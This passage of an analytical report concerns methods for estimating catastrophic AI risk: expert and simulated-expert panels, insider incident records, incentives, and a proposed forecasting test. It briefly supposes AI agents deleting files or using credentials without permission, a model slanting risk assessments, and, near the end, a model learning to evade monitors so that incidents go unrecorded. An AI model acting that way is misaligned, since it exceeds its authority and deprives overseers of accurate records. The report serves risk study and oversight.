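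Readers can't combine the 24 risks as if they were independent, because the categories overlap. For example, AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits into two of them. If 18 of the risks were independent and had a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but that calculation doesn't hold for overlapping risks. Some of the 272 experts may work for AI developers, but the study reports only pooled answers, so readers can't tell whether insiders see the risks differently.

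One of these lines of research has produced a forecast that researchers could check. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists in biosecurity or virology to predict the result of a randomised trial, which measured how much access to language models helped people do laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the superforecasters were more accurate. Once the forecasters had seen the result and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak moved much closer together. The trial couldn't show whether those estimates had become more accurate, because it tested only laboratory skill. The forecasters themselves thought that skill and outbreak risk were only loosely linked. If a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, they would expect the chance of an outbreak only to double.

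### Too few experts, and simulated ones

These panels are hard to assemble. Murray, Barrett and colleagues found that a single risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists, who thought useful estimates require people who know both a field such as virology and how AI is developing. Few people know both. The participants thought superforecasters might partly make up for the shortage but were unsure whether they could judge such technical questions.

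Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, used language models as simulated experts. Each panel had five experts, all running on the same model but with different professional backgrounds written into their instructions. The panels estimated how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks with published success rates. For each estimate, the researchers hid the rate in question and showed the panel the others. With the two strongest models, the correlation between estimates and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

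An average error of five percentage points is small for a success rate of 40%, but a method with that error can't distinguish 1% from 0.1%. The simulated experts were also overconfident. The ranges they gave contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

The panels depended heavily on knowing which AI agents they were judging. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tasks, the correlation became negative on two of the three sets. On one set, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. A developer's next model is often in that position, and a simulated expert would learn very little from its name.

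Simulated experts also gave mixed results in the ransomware study. On average, their probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% too low, the expected loss would be underestimated by a factor of 37. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, perhaps because all of them were Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different instructions.

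The ForecastBench rankings suggested that AI could catch up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions if trends continued. Jackson and colleagues point out that such benchmarks have not yet targeted the technical questions most relevant to AI risk. Nobody appears to have shown that AI forecasts are accurate for events with a chance of 1% or less. It would be easy to test AI forecasters on thousands of questions about small risks, since they don't get tired, but harder to find that many questions with known outcomes.

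For catastrophes, a simulated expert may only repeat what people have written. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked language models a question copied word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey is public, so the models may have learned its results in training, in which case agreement among the models would add little to the survey. Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem that the models are the same kind of system as the ones whose risks they estimate. A model capable enough to recognise a risk assessment might slant its answers.

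### What insiders can see

A developer's staff have information that outside experts and simulated experts lack. They know about near misses, such as a model that gets past one safeguard before another stops it. Suppose a company's records show 40 such cases in a year, and the last safeguard fails once in 200 cases. The chance of at least one serious incident that year is then about 18%. An outsider who knows only that nothing serious happened has only weak evidence that the risk is low, because a year without a serious incident has an 82% chance if the risk is 18% and a 99% chance if the risk is 1%.

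Insiders also know how often people use a model. A failure with a 1 in 10 million chance per conversation would happen about ten times a week on a service with 100 million weekly conversations. An employee with access to the logs could count these failures, while an outsider would have to guess both the rate and the number of conversations.

Knowledge of unreleased models may be even more useful. The 2026 panel's median estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 was about 12 times higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. Employees who work with the next model have early evidence about how fast progress will be.

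But access to information doesn't make people good at turning it into probabilities. In the laboratory trial, the specialists did worse than superforecasters. Based on its experiments with software developers, METR doubts that employees can judge how AI affects their own work, especially with models they have barely used. A company could instead give its records to outside forecasters under a confidentiality agreement, then compare their forecasts with those of its own staff to find out whether staff add anything beyond the records.

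### Employees with something to lose

An employee who owns shares in her company may lose money if a high estimate of risk delays a product, and she may annoy the people who decide on her promotion. At NASA, the managers with a schedule to defend gave the lowest estimates. But incentives can also push estimates up. A safety team may get more staff if the danger looks large. People who worry about AI are also probably more likely to join such a team.

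Paying for accuracy would not solve this for small risks. Suppose an employee thinks a risk is 1% but would gain $1,000 by saying 0.1%. Under the log score, the false answer lowers her expected score by only 0.014 points, so each point would have to be worth about $71,000 to offset the $1,000. If the event then happened, she would lose about $327,000 for honestly forecasting 1%, and hardly any employee would accept such terms.

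It would be more practical to make it safer for employees to give estimates. An outside body could question them privately and show the company only the set of answers, without names. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought the same organisation should not both audit a developer and provide services to it. The evidence for independence comes mainly from a few cases like the shuttle, and none of the panels in this field has tested whether anonymity makes estimates more accurate. A developer could measure how much anonymity changes estimates by asking a random half of its staff to answer anonymously and the other half to sign their names. If the anonymous median were 0.5% and the signed median 0.1%, the gap would be a sign of pressure, although it would not show which figure was right.

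Employees may also fear that a written estimate will end up in a lawsuit or a newspaper. The workshop participants proposed legal protection for people and companies that disclose a risk in good faith, and different levels of access for the public and for trusted technical bodies. They also pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, an independent channel set up because companies were reluctant to give safety data directly to regulators. That system is an encouraging precedent for reporting incidents, but it does not collect probability estimates of future ones.

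Forecasting schemes inside a company can attract many participants. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* reports that about 20% of Google's employees placed bets in an internal market over three years. An internal scheme would also keep confidential information inside the company. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are trying to stop employees from using such information to bet on public markets.

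Betting works badly for very small probabilities, though. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a disaster happens within a year sells for 1 cent. An employee who thinks the true chance is 0.1% can bet against the disaster by risking 99 cents to win 1. Her expected profit is 0.9 cents, a return of less than 1% for the year, so she has little reason to correct the price. Asking for private estimates avoids this problem.

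### Colleagues with the same assumptions

METR's advice to survey more people helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose that each expert's log-odds contain an error with variance σ², and that the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*. The variance of the average of *n* experts is then

σ² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

If the correlation *r* between colleagues' errors is 0.5, the average of 16 colleagues' forecasts is about as accurate as the average of 1.9 independent experts' forecasts. Surveying 132 colleagues raises this only to 2.0. But if a company surveys 16 employees and 16 outsiders, whose errors are correlated with one another's but not with the employees', the combined average is about as accurate as that of 3.8 independent experts. Adding 16 outsiders helps much more than adding 116 colleagues, provided the outsiders really do make different mistakes.

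Outsiders can also list dangers that a company's own staff have missed. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. The proposal sensibly separates imagining a disaster from judging how likely it is. It has not been tried, so it is unclear whether underwriters would make better estimates than engineers.

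### Models that change before feedback arrives

AI models change faster than people can learn from forecasts about them. On 6 March 2026, METR began its official review of Anthropic's February section on automated research, and it shared its final versions with the company on 27 April. By then, Anthropic had published a risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model that the review did not cover.

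An employee's own record would be out of date just as quickly. Suppose she makes five forecasts of 1% each week, and her company replaces its main model every three months. She would make about 65 forecasts between replacements. The chance that none of those events happens is 52% if the true rate is 1%, and still 14% if it is 3%.

Questions that resolve sooner and records pooled across many employees would provide faster feedback. Jackson and colleagues report general agreement at the workshop that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model, should prompt a revision of risk estimates regardless of the schedule. Whether forecasters' calibration carries over from one model to the next is unknown. The benefit of the Good Judgment Project's training lasted through a forecasting year, but most of its questions were about governments and wars, not about systems that are replaced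 every few months.

### A proposed test on minor incidents

The following test is this report's own proposal, and nobody has run it. A developer would ask its staff to forecast minor incidents that it can count from its own records, such as whether an AI agent working on a particular project will, in the next week, delete a file without permission or use a password that nobody gave it. With one question per project each week, 100 projects would provide 1,000 events to forecast in ten weeks.

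A random half of the staff would first take a short course on base rates and small probabilities. Both halves would forecast the same events and send their answers to an outside body. Reviewers who had not seen the forecasts would decide which incidents had happened. The organisers would also score a rule that repeats each project's past incident rate. If employees' forecasts were no more accurate than this rule, their inside knowledge would be adding nothing to the records.

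The table shows how much such a test could reveal at two levels of probability.

| Stated chance | Number of events | Incidents expected | Incidents observed | Chance of at least that many, if the forecasts are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 30 | Less than 1 in a million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 30 | Less than 1 in a million |

If experts gave each of 1,000 events a 1% chance of being an incident and 30 were, that would show the experts were overconfident. Three incidents among 1,000 events with forecasts of 0.1% would be weak evidence of overconfidence, even though the forecasts would be wrong by the same factor. The result would be statistically significant at the 5% level only with at least four incidents, and if the true rate were 0.3%, there would be only a 35% chance of seeing that many. A larger test, with 10,000 events from 100 projects,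 would take nearly two years, and the company might replace its models several times before it ended.

Comparing trained and untrained staff is also difficult. Suppose each group gives some events a 1% chance, and 2% of the trained group's events happen, compared with 3% of the untrained group's. With 1,000 separate events for each group, the expected counts are 20 and 30, and luck would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time even if the training had no effect. An 80% chance of a clear result would require about 3,800 events per group. Having both groups forecast the same events and comparing their log scores would require fewer, because luck in the outcomes would affect both groups' scores. If trained staff said 2% and untrained staff said 1% about events with a true chance of 3%, roughly 1,000 events would be enough.

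These calculations assume that the incidents are independent. If each software fault causes five incidents, the 10 expected incidents come from two faults, and 30 incidents come from six. Six or more faults would occur by chance 1.7% of the time, far more often than once in a million. The organisers should therefore count incidents with a shared cause as one event.

They would also need to know how many incidents the records miss, since Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its break-ins. The outside body could plant 100 harmless fake incidents and see how many the company's monitors catch. If the monitors catch 60, ten recorded incidents suggest that about 17 happened.

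### Why success might not extend to catastrophes

Employees could pass this test by learning how often familiar problems occur, since last month's count of minor incidents is often a good guide to next month's. There is no such count for a catastrophe that has never happened, and its causes may not appear in the company's records. In the reactor studies, analysts estimated the failures on their lists fairly well but missed other failures.

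A catastrophe is also likely to require several safeguards to fail together, while a minor incident may require only one failure. Suppose that each of three safeguards fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three will fail together once in a million cases. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables all three, they will fail together once in a thousand. Employees who correctly forecast each safeguard's failure rate but assumed the failures were independent could underestimate the chance of a joint failure by a factor of a thousand. They might not discover the error from a record of 1,000 cases, because even at the higher rate there is a 37% chance that the record contains no joint failure. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, although AI capabilities tend to improve together.

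A model that deliberately hid incidents would make the records misleading as well as incomplete. If it learned to avoid the monitors, recorded incidents would fall, and employees who had forecast fewer incidents would score better as the danger grew.

A poor result would be easier to interpret than a good one. Suppose employees forecast events in systems they work with every day, and 3% of the events they give a 1% chance happen. The company should not then rely on the same employees' estimate that a catastrophe has a 0.01% chance.
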